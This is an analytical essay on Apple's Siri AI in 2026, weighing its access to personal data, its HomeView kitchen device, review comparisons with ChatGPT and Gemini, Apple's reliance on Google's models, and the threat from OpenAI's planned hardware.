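Rival assistants can also use data stored outside their own memory. OpenAI lets people connect ChatGPT to Gmail and Google Calendar, and Anthropic offers similar connections for Claude. In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. If the mother's itinerary is in Gmail, any of these assistants might find it. Ternus's claim that nobody else can use this information in the same way is therefore too strong for mail and calendars.

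The argument is more convincing for text messages. Apple does not let other companies' apps read the Messages app on an iPhone, and a mother is at least as likely to text her flight number as to email it. Siri AI can also use what is on the screen without the user copying anything. A connected chatbot brings mail to its company's servers, where that company's retention rules apply, while Siri AI searches on the device and sends only harder requests to servers that Apple designed not to retain them.

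Apple's advantage is therefore largest for people who mainly use Apple's own apps. It is much smaller for someone whose family uses WhatsApp and whose employer uses Gmail, unless the makers of those apps cooperate.

### Who and what Siri AI leaves out

Apple says personal context extends to third-party apps when their developers add the apps' contents to Spotlight. A messaging company that would prefer people to use its own assistant has little reason to do this, and its users can't fix that by changing a setting. Siri AI's answer would leave out dinner plans in such an app, possibly without any sign that something was missing.

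Language is another limit. Siri AI came out in English on 14 September 2026. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* listed the five languages due in October, and Apple announced the arrival of more languages on 26 October. The five did not include German, Italian or Chinese, which Apple Intelligence supports for other features.

Availability also varies by region. When Apple announced Siri AI, it said the initial release in the European Union would cover Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not iPhones, iPads or watches. In a headline on its news site, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open themselves to competitors. Apple said it was looking for a solution that would preserve privacy and security. In China, Siri AI was unavailable on every device while Apple dealt with regulators.

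Wherever it is available, Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max, or an iPhone 16 or later. The standard iPhone 15, released in September 2023, can't run it. The larger on-device model requires an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max, or a recent iPad or Mac with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. These limits fit poorly with the pitch to "everyday people," because people who don't care much about technology tend to keep their phones for years.

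Some features that depend on powerful server models also have daily limits. 9to5Mac reported from the September event that most paid iCloud+ plans raise those limits.

### A HomeView in a shared kitchen

On a HomeView in the kitchen, "my mother" might be any of several people, and one of them may be standing at the sink.

In its press release for the device, Apple says HomeView recognises up to six people by their faces and gives each one a personal home screen. It can then show that person's content from Messages, FaceTime, Calendar, Reminders and Find My, the app that shows where friends and family are. But Siri AI needs a paired iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence to use personal context, which Joswiak says in the release comes "from your iPhone".

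HomeView also relies on the phone for much of its security. It has only an ordinary camera and lacks Face ID, the depth-sensing system that unlocks an iPhone. John Gruber, of the blog Daring Fireball, asked Apple how this could be safe. Miller (2026) reports in *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* that Apple's representatives replied that they presume a home to be a safe space. They added that HomeView recognises a person, by face or voice, only if that person has recently unlocked a registered device that is on the home Wi-Fi.

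The phone check is a sensible precaution against a burglar or a visitor with a photograph, since HomeView will not show a person's messages while that person is out with their phone. It does less against family. If one sister is upstairs with a phone she has just unlocked, the phone check is satisfied, and only the camera can stop a sister who looks like her from seeing her messages. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes*, reports that HomeView locks a profile after three attempts with a fake face, which is a different problem from a real face that looks similar.

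According to Levytam's *Apple Explains How HomeView Protects Camera and Microphone Data* (2026), Apple also protects face and voice recognition by running them behind Secure Exclaves, parts of the system isolated from the rest of the software. Indicators show when the camera or microphone is active.

The most explicit rules for reading messages aloud are those for Apple's older HomePod speakers. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* explains that members of a household can turn on Personal Requests, after which Siri matches the speaker's voice and can read that person's messages, check their calendar and make calls. HomeView appears to follow the same principle, using faces as well as voices to recognize people, so it may read out only the messages of the person who asks. But recognition controls only who can ask. Anyone nearby can hear the message, including the person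 it is about, and the sender has no say in this.

Guests can use the device to ask Siri AI about almost any subject and to access the household's shared photo albums and music. On a HomePod, they can also set timers and ask for the weather or the news, and the music they request plays from the main user's account without affecting that user's recommendations. Household members without a compatible phone get much the same from Siri AI: general knowledge, conversation and help finding music. These members probably include young children and a grandfather with an iPhone 14.

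Once the mother has landed and is a guest in the kitchen, she might ask HomeView when her flight home leaves. Siri AI can look up the flight only if she gives the flight number. Her son's messages may contain it, but they are private to him. If he asks the same question from the same spot, he can get an answer. Both outcomes follow Apple's rules, though the mother might reasonably find this odd.

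The first reviews suggest a more basic problem with Siri AI's speed and accuracy. In a round-up two days after HomeView went on sale, Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026) reported that reviewers liked the hardware but that most disliked Siri AI, which they found slow and often wrong. Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026) pointed readers to a video demonstration spoiled by the assistant's failures. Steele (2026), in *Apple HomeView review*, was more positive and found that the device made a variety of household tasks more convenient. The reviewers were using software in its first days, and Apple can improve it. But HomeView answers personal questions only for people who have recently unlocked a phone that can run Siri AI itself, so they could ask the phone instead.

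## Whether Siri has to match ChatGPT

The early complaints about HomeView matter because Apple's pitch depends on how many mistakes an ordinary user will accept. Tom's Guide ran the boldest version of the pitch as a headline in October, that Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT. The wording wasn't Ternus's, but others had made a serious argument for the idea before he became chief executive. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argued that because Apple had 2.2 billion devices in use and controlled everything from the chip to the App Store, it didn't have to compete on model performance and only had to build AI into its products well.

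Apple's executives gave the argument in fragments. Put together, it has three premises:

1. Most requests by ordinary users do not need a frontier model.
2. For many of these requests, access to the user's data and apps matters more than a better model.
3. Apple can supply that access better than a rival's app can.

If all three are true, people can find Siri useful enough to keep using it even if it doesn't give the best answers.

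### Whether ordinary requests need a frontier model

The most common uses of voice assistants don't require one of the world's most capable models, which gives the premise some support. 9to5Mac's *Seven years later, people still haven't changed how they use Siri*, written while Apple's customers were still waiting for the new Siri, describes a survey that found much the same uses as in 2018. Particle.news' *Survey Shows Siri Use Stuck on Basics as Apple's Overhaul Drags On* gives the pollster YouGov's figures for the top uses, which were the weather (59%), music (51%), quick answers from the web (47%), timers or alarms (40%) and hands-free calls (39%).

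But people formed those habits with assistants that could do little else. *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri* (Caswell, 2026) raised this problem the day after Apple announced Siri AI, four months before Caswell wrote the Tom's Guide article about what Siri doesn't need. Caswell accepted that Apple had finally fixed Siri, but argued that ChatGPT and autonomous agents had meanwhile changed what people want from AI. On this view, Siri AI could be "too little too late" even if it did everything Apple promised.

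ChatGPT's popularity is good evidence for Caswell's view. Its users mostly want advice, information and help with writing, and everyday requests aren't always easy. One swap in the nurse's rota, for example, can create two night shifts in a row elsewhere. Someone who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit arguably needs a reliable answer more than a programmer does, because the programmer can run the code and see if it fails.

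Writing is a particular difficulty for Apple. According to InternetUA's *Apple пояснила, чому Siri AI не намагається стати ще одним ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TIME profile, the magazine noted that Siri AI cannot program as well as OpenAI's specialised tools or handle text as confidently as Claude. Joswiak's everyday people can do without programming, but many of them use AI to write.

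The best argument that Siri doesn't have to match ChatGPT is that the top models are improving faster than most people's needs are growing. A letter to a landlord is no harder to write in 2026 than it was in 2023, but small models have become much better at it. A task that once needed the best model may soon need only a cheap one. Ordinary users may also be patient. In Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), Constellation Research analyst Ray Wang says it doesn't matter to consumers if Apple takes longer, though it does matter to software developers.

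This reply works less well for agents, because errors accumulate over a long task. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. A difference between models that nobody would notice in a single answer could decide whether an agent can book a family holiday. The premise is probably true of most requests people make now, but it will be weaker if ordinary users start to delegate whole errands.

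### Access against a better model

A Gizmodo reviewer who used Siri AI for a month asked it what foods his girlfriend liked. He had never told it who she was. It found the answer in his notes and in messages she had sent when they started dating, and added that she doesn't like salad. Without access to his notes and messages, even the most capable model could only have guessed.

However, a model can have the right data and misinterpret it. When a writer for Cult of Mac asked about a dessert from a party "a while back", Siri AI identified the strawberry jello pretzel salad but dated the party to six years earlier, when it had been the month before. The mistake was harmless for a menu, but a similar one about a prescription or a tenancy agreement could be serious.

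Access and model quality are therefore complements more than substitutes. An assistant needs access to attempt a personal request at all, but whether it gets the request right depends largely on the model. A better model also makes access more valuable, since it can do more with ten years of email. This weakens the premise in the long run, because a rival with a better model would gain more from any access it got.

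For now the premise holds for commands and for simple look-ups, which mostly require finding the right message. Three of the top five uses in the YouGov survey, music, timers and calls, depend on control of an app or the phone. An assistant can't start a timer on a device it doesn't control, however well it reasons. The other two, weather and web answers, need little beyond a location and an internet connection. The premise applies least to the things people mainly ask of ChatGPT, although a draft to the nurse's manager would be better if the assistant had read their earlier messages.

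### Whether Apple can supply access better

Federico Viticci, who reviewed the beta for MacStories in July, found ChatGPT and Claude extremely intelligent inside their own apps, and Siri AI intelligent enough for routine tasks across the whole operating system. Part of the difference is setup. *It's not too late for Apple to get AI right*, an article from before Apple released Siri AI, lists the steps for connecting another app to ChatGPT: installing the app, getting through a permission screen full of warnings, and signing in with a password and sometimes a security code. Even then, ChatGPT could work with only one app at a time. A programmer will put up with this setup once, but a parent who has never opened a chatbot probably won't.

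The most direct comparison is a June 2026 test by Android Authority. The reviewer asked each assistant to find a lunch invitation, draft an email in reply and add the lunch to the calendar. Siri AI did this in three steps, reading the message and then writing the email and scheduling the lunch on the first try. Gemini could not find the message, even though the reviewer had switched on its connection to Messages. After several attempts, it also failed to find a test invitation in the reviewer's email. The reviewer spent five frustrating minutes on the task with Gemini.

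Siri AI clearly won, but the result doesn't quite support the premise. Google makes Gemini, Gmail and Android, so it has much the same advantages on its own products that Apple has on the iPhone, and it still lost. The test mostly shows that Apple had connected the parts better by June 2026, which Google could fix in an update.

An app maker such as OpenAI has a harder problem on the iPhone, because Apple decides what other companies' apps can reach. Regulators could change that. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European rules cover virtual assistants, but that the EU had not designated any by mid-September 2026. If the EU did, or if it more strictly enforced the duties that already apply to Apple's operating systems, Apple might have to give rivals some of the access it gives Siri.

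Apple has also begun to open Siri to rivals by choice. Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple planned to let services other than ChatGPT answer questions through Siri. But Apple can pass a question to a rival without giving it a searchable index of someone's messages. Apple's advantage in access to personal data may last for years, but it depends on the company's own rules as much as on its engineering.

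### How far behind Siri can be

The argument allows Siri to be worse than ChatGPT at some things. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates how much worse it can be.

Assistant A can reach the user's messages and apps. It succeeds on 90% of personal requests and 70% of general ones. Assistant B has a better model but less access, and succeeds on 50% of personal requests and 90% of general ones. Suppose someone makes 30 requests in a week, of which 10 are personal and 20 are general:

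- A succeeds on 9 personal and 14 general requests, or 23 in all.
- B succeeds on 5 personal and 18 general requests, also 23 in all.

If *p* is the share of requests that are personal, A's overall success rate is 0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), or 0.7 + 0.2*p*. B's is 0.5*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.4*p*. The two rates are equal when *p* is one third, and A does better when *p* is higher.

The result depends heavily on these numbers. If B's maker persuades users to connect their mail and calendars, raising B's success on personal requests from 50% to 70%, A needs half of all requests to be personal. If B stays at 50% but A finds the wrong message too often, and its success on personal requests falls to 60%, A needs two thirds.

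Probably less than a third of what people ask AI is personal in this sense. Most of what they ask ChatGPT could come from anyone. The share is probably much higher for phone requests, particularly if commands count as personal because they need control of the device. We can't tell from the YouGov figures, which appear to count how many people use an assistant for each purpose, not how often. Siri AI could therefore be better than ChatGPT for the requests people already bring to Siri but worse for their AI use overall.

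Even if A beats B, it also has to save people more trouble than it causes. Suppose, again for illustration, that each correct answer saves a minute and each wrong one wastes five, because the user drives to the airport too early or has to apologise to a friend. The assistant is then worth using only if it is right more than five times in six, or about 83% of the time. A meets that threshold on personal requests but not on general ones, and B does the reverse. A much less reliable assistant would do for requests for a song or a joke, where an error does almost no harm.

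The old Siri shows why this threshold matters. It had much of the access that Apple now emphasises, including the side button, the microphone and control of the alarms, and people still complained about it. In the YouGov survey, 27% said assistants often misinterpreted their requests, which is a problem with understanding rather than access. According to BusinessGhana's *Apple's internal tests show Siri isn't quite ready to beat ChatGPT*, Bloomberg reported that Apple's own research had found ChatGPT 25% more accurate than the old Siri and able to answer 30% more questions.

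In June 2025, the analyst Gene Munster compared the old Siri with ChatGPT. MacDailyNews' *Gene Munster's grades* (2025) reports that he gave Siri an F and ChatGPT an A. The results improved when Siri worked with ChatGPT, but this took 5 to 10 seconds on average. Munster concluded that the old Siri was still just a voice-activated search tool.

Siri AI has improved most on this kind of misunderstanding. A reviewer for Techlicious spent two weeks in the summer of 2026 comparing it with the old Siri on everyday tasks. After turning on a 7:30 alarm, the reviewer asked what other alarms were set around then. Siri AI listed the ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and when told to turn "those" on too, it did. The reviewer called the new version a clear improvement, mostly because it follows what the user is saying, though a couple of the features Apple promotes most were disappointing. Handling a request like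 this takes a better model than Apple offered in 2025, but not a frontier model.

### The comparative tests

The fullest published comparison with ChatGPT is a list of ten questions. Grabham (2026), in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*, put them to both assistants in July, about two months before Apple released Siri AI. He asked for:

- the way from Times Square to Coney Island by public transport, with the time and the fare
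- the answers to three riddles, about a farmer's sheep, the price of a ball, and machines that make widgets
- the weather for someone flying from London to Sydney the next day
- the winner of the 2034 World Cup
- a view on whether lying is ever acceptable
- a four-line poem about Wi-Fi in the style of a medieval bard
- something the assistant didn't know, and how it would find out
- the time at which two trains would meet.

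Grabham found the answers very similar on six of the ten: the journey, the three riddles, the World Cup and the ethics of lying. He preferred ChatGPT's poem. Siri AI did better on the trains, because ChatGPT first gave the time as 11:12 and then worked out that it was 11:13 and 20 seconds. ChatGPT pointed out that the weather question was ambiguous and gave forecasts for both cities. Siri AI assumed the traveller meant Sydney, which Grabham thought most people would want. He named no overall winner, but liked Siri AI's shorter answers and thought them generally very accurate.

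In Stuff's transcript, both assistants gave the subway fare as $2.90, but New York had raised it to $3 in January. Siri AI forecast cloud and possible drizzle in Sydney, while ChatGPT forecast sun, apparently for the same day, which was the wrong one. The flight takes most of 24 hours and Sydney is nine hours ahead of London in July, so someone who leaves tomorrow lands the day after tomorrow. A reviewer who compares two answers with each other can easily miss an error they share.

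Grabham adapted the questions from an earlier comparison with Gemini, and Stuff disclosed that ChatGPT wrote the questions for that one. The ball and widget questions come from a famous psychology test, and their answers will appear many times in any large model's training data. None of the ten questions requires the user's mail, messages or calendar, so the test covers only general requests. According to the argument, Siri AI should lose on those, but it roughly held its own.

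That is encouraging for Apple, but ten questions are too few to measure a success rate. An assistant that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right in about one in 20 such tests. A tester would need roughly 200 questions per assistant to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one.

TechRadar published two more personal comparisons. In *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, from 18 September, Graham Barlow gave Siri AI five tasks he normally gives to ChatGPT Voice and wrote that he hadn't expected it to be so good. His expectations were low because the old Siri had responded to almost anything interesting by offering to ask ChatGPT. His surprise therefore reflects how much Siri has improved more than how close it is to ChatGPT.

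Jason Cipriani compared Siri AI with Gemini for much longer, often typing the same prompt into both during the first six weeks of the beta. He used Siri AI on a Mac and two iPads. In TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, he says he distrusted Siri AI at first because, unlike Gemini, it offered no choice of model. He changed his mind after installing it on an iPhone. He already swiped down and typed dozens of times a day, and now the same gesture brought up Siri AI. On a Pixel phone, he had to change settings and dismiss pop-ups before the power button would start a conversation with Gemini.

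Cipriani declared Apple the winner for its simplicity and integration, not its accuracy. He still thinks people who use AI for advanced work such as coding benefit from choosing the model. This is close to Joswiak's division, except that Cipriani divides people by what they are doing.

In 2019, the investment firm Loup Ventures, where Munster then worked, ran a larger test of older assistants, asking three of them 800 questions on phones. Google Assistant answered 93% correctly, Siri 83% and Amazon's Alexa 80%, but Siri came first for commands such as calling, texting and adding to a calendar. Siri has thus been behind on knowledge and ahead on control of the phone for at least seven years. Ternus now presents this pattern as an advantage, but it didn't make Siri popular in those years.

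Personal requests are harder to test on that scale because they depend on private data that outsiders can't check, such as what the Gizmodo reviewer's girlfriend likes to eat. A fair test would load the same invented messages, emails and appointments onto an iPhone and an Android phone, then ask several hundred questions with known answers. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence on whether Siri AI is better at personal requests is a few reviewers' good and bad experiences. I give the Android Authority test more weight than the others because its task had several steps and a clear success or failure.

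### People who use both

Anyone with an iPhone can have both Siri and ChatGPT, so neither has to win, despite what a headline about beating ChatGPT suggests. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch* explains that holding a finger on the text field in the Siri app brings up a choice between the two. In the invented example, someone who sent every personal request to A and every general one to B would succeed 90% of the time, whatever the mix. That is better than either assistant can do alone, unless all the requests are of one kind.

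Siri AI would then need only to be the best choice for some requests, which is a much easier standard to meet. Convenience could even win it some of the general requests that both assistants can answer. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post written during the beta, describes turning to Siri first for trivia because summoning it is far more convenient than opening the ChatGPT app. The post calls it competent enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use.

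Using both well means deciding which assistant suits each request, and Cipriani liked Siri AI because it spared him that kind of decision. Many people will settle on one out of habit. Someone who opens ChatGPT for a hard question about a tenancy may stay there to ask about the weather, and Apple can't stop them.

Apple does not appear to have published figures on how iPhone owners use Siri AI. The nearest evidence concerns the older arrangement, in which Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI said in a court filing that this feature was "dramatically underperforming" and that Apple Intelligence "saw minimal usage", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was 'dramatically underperforming'*. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) traces the complaint to a lawsuit involving Elon Musk's AI company. Homola (2026),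 in *Propadák jako alibi?*, notes that the key numbers in the filing are blacked out and that OpenAI is using the failure as part of its defence. OpenAI therefore had a reason to make the feature look unimportant.

If OpenAI's description is roughly right, putting a strong model inside Siri was not enough to attract users. The design may have been to blame. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) reports that users had to say or type "ChatGPT" to get its answers, which contained less than those in OpenAI's own app. People who wanted ChatGPT had good reason to open that app instead.

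Early figures for Siri AI would need careful reading too. Barlow didn't get the new assistant just by updating his iPhone. He had to find Siri in the settings, join a waiting list for the beta and wait for approval. He got in quickly, but people who look for a waiting list in the first week are much more likely to be enthusiasts than parents who have never opened a chatbot.

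## Relying on Google's model and on Apple's own devices

Siri can do without the best model only if Apple can keep getting a good one from another company. Apple's executives also expect people to use AI through Apple's devices, whichever company builds the AI. If they are right about both, Apple can leave the race for the best model to others without much harm to itself.

### The agreement with Google

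Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a short joint statement in January 2026. Google's Gemini models and cloud technology would be the basis for the next generation of Apple Foundation Models. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models.

The companies gave no price or end date. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The Financial Times later reported that the contract could bring Google several billion dollars over time. The two reports are compatible if the agreement lasts a few years.

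The day after Apple presented Siri AI, Joswiak told Trevor Long of the Australian site EFTM that it runs on "entirely new models" made with the help of Google's, not on the Gemini app or service (*Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI*, 2026). Some people had concluded that Siri AI would be Google's chatbot under another name, and Joswiak blamed the confusion on how many things Google calls Gemini.

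Joswiak's distinction is sound, and it matters for privacy because it determines whose service receives a request. It matters much less for Apple's independence, because Apple depends on Google for training material and for some of the computers that run Siri AI. A model trained on another model's outputs tends to inherit that model's limits, so Apple will probably want outputs from a better Gemini whenever it wants a much better Siri.

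### What the other companies spend

Capital spending is money for long-lived things such as buildings and machines, and at the largest technology companies much of it now goes on data centres and AI chips. Apple and Microsoft end their financial years at different times from the others, so the fairest comparison is by calendar year. These are approximate totals for 2025, the last full year, from the companies' quarterly accounts:

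| Company | Capital spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $91 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion |
| Apple | $12 billion |

Together, the other four spent more than 30 times as much as Apple. The gap was set to widen, because early in 2026 Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The Nightly's *Apple's new boss John Ternus needs to restore its magic*, a comment piece from April, describes Apple's rivals as each spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. That is too high for any of them in 2025 alone, but about right for some if their 2026 plans are included. The piece also argues that nobody expects Ternus to follow them.

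The table exaggerates the difference in some ways. Microsoft and Meta include leased equipment in their totals, and Amazon's includes warehouses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computers to other businesses, so they would be building data centres even if they had no assistant. Apple is now one of Google's customers, and its payments to Google are a running cost that its capital spending doesn't include. Some of Google's spending on data centres in effect goes towards Siri AI.

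Still, Apple is plainly making a different bet, that several companies will go on selling strong models. If they do, Apple has avoided an enormous expense and can buy from whichever is cheapest, but if only one or two have a model worth buying, those companies can set the terms.

### If Google raised its price or held something back

A higher price would be the easiest problem for Apple to absorb. Apple made a net profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a $1 billion fee is less than 1% of that profit. If Google charged ten times as much, the fee would be about 9%.

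Google also has a good reason not to provoke Apple, because it pays Apple far more than Apple pays it. Court documents show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser, roughly 20 times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. The balance could shift if people ask an assistant instead of searching. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time. Google responded that it was still seeing more searches overall, including from Apple's devices.

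It would be more damaging if Google kept its newest models for itself, and there is a fairly close precedent. Google supplied the maps on the first iPhone in 2007. Two years later it gave Android phones spoken turn-by-turn directions, but it never added them to the iPhone's maps app while it was the supplier. The companies reportedly disagreed over how much branding and user data Google would get in return. In September 2012 Apple replaced Google's maps with its own, which had so many errors that Tim Cook apologised and suggested that customers use competitors' apps in the meantime. Apple no longer depended on Google for maps, but iPhone owners had worse ones until Apple caught up.

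With AI, it could be harder to tell if Google is holding back. Google might let Apple train on last year's Gemini while its own Android phones got this year's. People who use Siri AI to find a flight number probably wouldn't notice, but they might if they asked it to rebook the flight, which takes several steps. The companies haven't published some of their terms, including whether Google has promised Apple its newest models.

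A court could also interfere with Apple's use of Google's model. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, its assistant or the Gemini app, but allowed it to keep paying for placement. He then limited default deals to one year, and both sides appealed. Joswiak's distinction helps Apple here too, because these orders cover how Google distributes its own products, and Apple's models are not the Gemini app. The greater danger is indirect, because if a higher court banned Google's search payments, Apple would lose far more than it reportedly pays for Gemini.

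Competition authorities could also object to the agreement itself. When it was announced, Elon Musk complained that it concentrated too much power in Google, which already has Android and Chrome. Musk is not neutral, because his company xAI competes with Google, but a regulator could make the same argument.

### Whether Apple could switch

Siri AI's design should let Apple change suppliers. Apple owns the search index, the software that coordinates a request and the connections to apps, so it could replace the model and users would still press the same button. It would then have to train new models, test them in every language and make sure they chose the right action in each app. Eight months passed between the joint statement and the release of Siri AI, and the two companies had been talking well before that, so a switch could easily take a year.

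The other suppliers all have drawbacks. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, said in January 2026 that Apple had planned to rebuild Siri around Anthropic's Claude, but that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling each year for three years. OpenAI is planning its own devices, and Apple is suing it.

Meta has recently become a more interesting possible supplier. In October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Parekh reports in *'Doing What It Takes' in AI* that Meta worked with Apple to make the model run on two top-end Mac Studios, which cost about $10,800 each. It was the companies' first public partnership in years. Apple could in principle run a model like this on its own servers without depending on the supplier's continued goodwill, since published weights are hard to take back. But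 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, acknowledges that Muse Spark Open is less advanced than Muse Wonder, which Meta keeps closed. Parekh also notes that Meta had pulled back from open models before this release, and it could do so again.

Apple could probably always find a decent model, which is enough for most of what people ask Siri. It is much less certain that Apple could always find one of the best. The companies that build those also sell assistants, and they will be more tempted to keep their models to themselves as the models become more valuable.

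### Superintelligence on an iPhone

Ternus argues that people will still need a physical device to access superintelligence, whoever builds it, and that they will want that device to be Apple's.

Ternus had made a related case in September, at his first keynote as chief executive. Popa (2026) reports for The Next Web in *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone* that he asked the audience to imagine designing an AI device from scratch. It would need a constant connection, a decent display, good cameras and microphones, a long battery life and the ability to work easily with other things. Some people inside Apple thought he was about to introduce the home hub, but he said the iPhone was already the ideal device.

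Popa passes on Gurman's interpretation that Ternus had no alternative. Apple had no revolutionary mobile product to show, so the current iPhones were its best showcase for Siri AI. That may well be true, but a company's only option can still be a good one. The list of requirements deserves more suspicion, because anyone who starts with a display, cameras and a long battery life will end up with a phone. A different requirement, such as seeing what the owner sees without being taken out of a pocket, would lead to glasses.

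Apple's answer to that is the screen. *I love this place, it's in my blood*, TechRadar's interview with Ternus and Joswiak, gives Apple's view that people want displays because they take in information much better by eye than by ear, and that the phone isn't losing significance. This is convincing for a map or a list of flights, but less so for a timer or a song.

Superintelligence is a harder test of Ternus's argument. A company that had such an AI could use it to design devices, and could decide whose devices connected to it. Apple would keep its advantage in factories, suppliers and shops for a while, since these take years to build, so the argument is quite strong for the first few years after a breakthrough. After that, it assumes that the company with the breakthrough will want Apple as a partner, which is much the same assumption Apple makes about Google.

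### OpenAI's hardware

OpenAI would prefer not to need Apple. In May 2025 it announced that it was buying io Products, a hardware start-up founded by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) describes the viral video in which Ive and Altman hugged and drank espressos at a San Francisco café.

Asked about these plans, Joswiak told TIME, "We don't feel threatened," and cited Apple's integration of hardware, software and services. His next remark, about believers in superintelligence, suggests he expects OpenAI's device to appeal mainly to them.

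Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge that, because the company has not shown the device. Reports about it differ:

- In April 2026 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for following Apple's suppliers, claimed that OpenAI was preparing a phone with the chip companies Qualcomm and MediaTek and the manufacturer Luxshare. Macworld's *9 reasons why the ChatGPTphone isn't an iPhone threat* (2026) covered the claim and doubted that it would worry Ternus.
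- In July Bloomberg reported that the first product would be a smart speaker with no screen. It would have a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*.
- In September Gurman wrote that OpenAI was close to launching an "AI-first computer".

These could be different products or different descriptions of the same one. As late as 26 November, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* that it wasn't obvious what an OpenAI device would look like or even do. According to Edwards, all that was known was that OpenAI hopes it will replace the iPhone as the world's most popular piece of consumer electronics.

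If the speaker comes first, it will compete with HomeView more than with the iPhone. Ulanoff (2026), in *Relax, Apple, OpenAI's rumored AI smart speaker plans are no threat*, thought a human-like speaker without a screen sounded terrible. But reviewers complained most about HomeView's assistant, and OpenAI could offer a good one, so Joswiak's confidence in Apple's integration looks weakest in the kitchen.

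Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI is slightly at odds with Joswiak's "We don't feel threatened". In July 2026 Apple was accusing OpenAI of systematically stealing its intellectual property. Gurman thought the case could disrupt OpenAI's attempt to rival the iPhone, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI could derail the AI giant's hardware ambitions* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had seen no evidence to support the claims, according to Mendes's *OpenAI says it has seen no evidence* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, also dismissed the idea that it needed Apple's secrets, MacRumors' *OpenAI President on Apple Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Apple might have sued over stolen secrets whether or not it felt threatened, so the lawsuit doesn't show that Joswiak was bluffing, though it does show that Apple takes OpenAI's effort seriously enough to fight it in court.

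The record of AI gadgets so far favours Apple. Humane, a start-up founded by former Apple employees, released a $699 wearable pin in 2024 that people could talk to instead of using a phone. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and Humane stopped selling it within a year. Meta's camera glasses have done much better, and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. But Meta's glasses need a phone for setup and many functions, so iPhone owners who use Meta's AI on them still use Apple's phone.

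Tony Fadell, who led the creation of the iPod and worked on the first iPhone, expects something similar from OpenAI. He told Edwards that OpenAI has to make hardware because Apple's privacy rules stop it from getting contextual information from the phone. It will therefore have to rebuild the phone's sensors in its own device, which Fadell imagines as a smartphone without a screen.

Fadell overstates the restriction. An iPhone app can use the location, microphone and camera with the owner's permission. But it generally can't keep the camera running in the background, and it can't read the owner's text messages. Those are serious limits for an assistant that is supposed to notice things without being asked.

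OpenAI badly wants to get around Apple, which is a reason for Apple to worry. But Fadell expects OpenAI's device to send its data through the owner's phone, so even a product meant to avoid the iPhone would probably depend on one.

### When an agent does the tapping

The most serious objection to Ternus is that people could go on carrying iPhones and care much less that Apple made them. Levy (2026) makes this case in the spring essay *Apple's Next CEO Needs to Launch a Killer AI Product*. He doubts people will still swipe through their phones to open Uber or Lyft by the end of the decade. He expects them to tell an AI agent to get them home, or the agent to work out where they need to go and have a car waiting.

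Suppose that agent belongs to OpenAI and runs on its servers. It can read the user's calendar, has a payment card and can book the car directly. The phone only has to send a short spoken request and perhaps show the number plate, which a cheap phone can do as well as an expensive one. Apple takes no commission on car rides, so it would lose no money on this trip, but it would lose a commission of up to 30% if the agent bought a film subscription on the web instead of through the App Store. Above all, the user would have less reason to pay for an iPhone next time, because the apps and habits that used to make it hard to switch would have moved to the agent.

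Something similar happened to mobile phone networks. They once decided which services appeared on a phone, but after 2007 they lost most of that influence to Apple and Google. They still make money, and iPhone users still depend on them away from home. People may reach superintelligence through an iPhone as they now reach Apple through a phone network.

Cue admitted in the same May 2025 testimony that people might not need an iPhone in ten years, "as crazy as it sounds". The case threatened Google's payments to Apple, so it suited Apple for him to describe technology as changing fast. Even so, he said it under oath, and it is hard to reconcile with Ternus's confidence.

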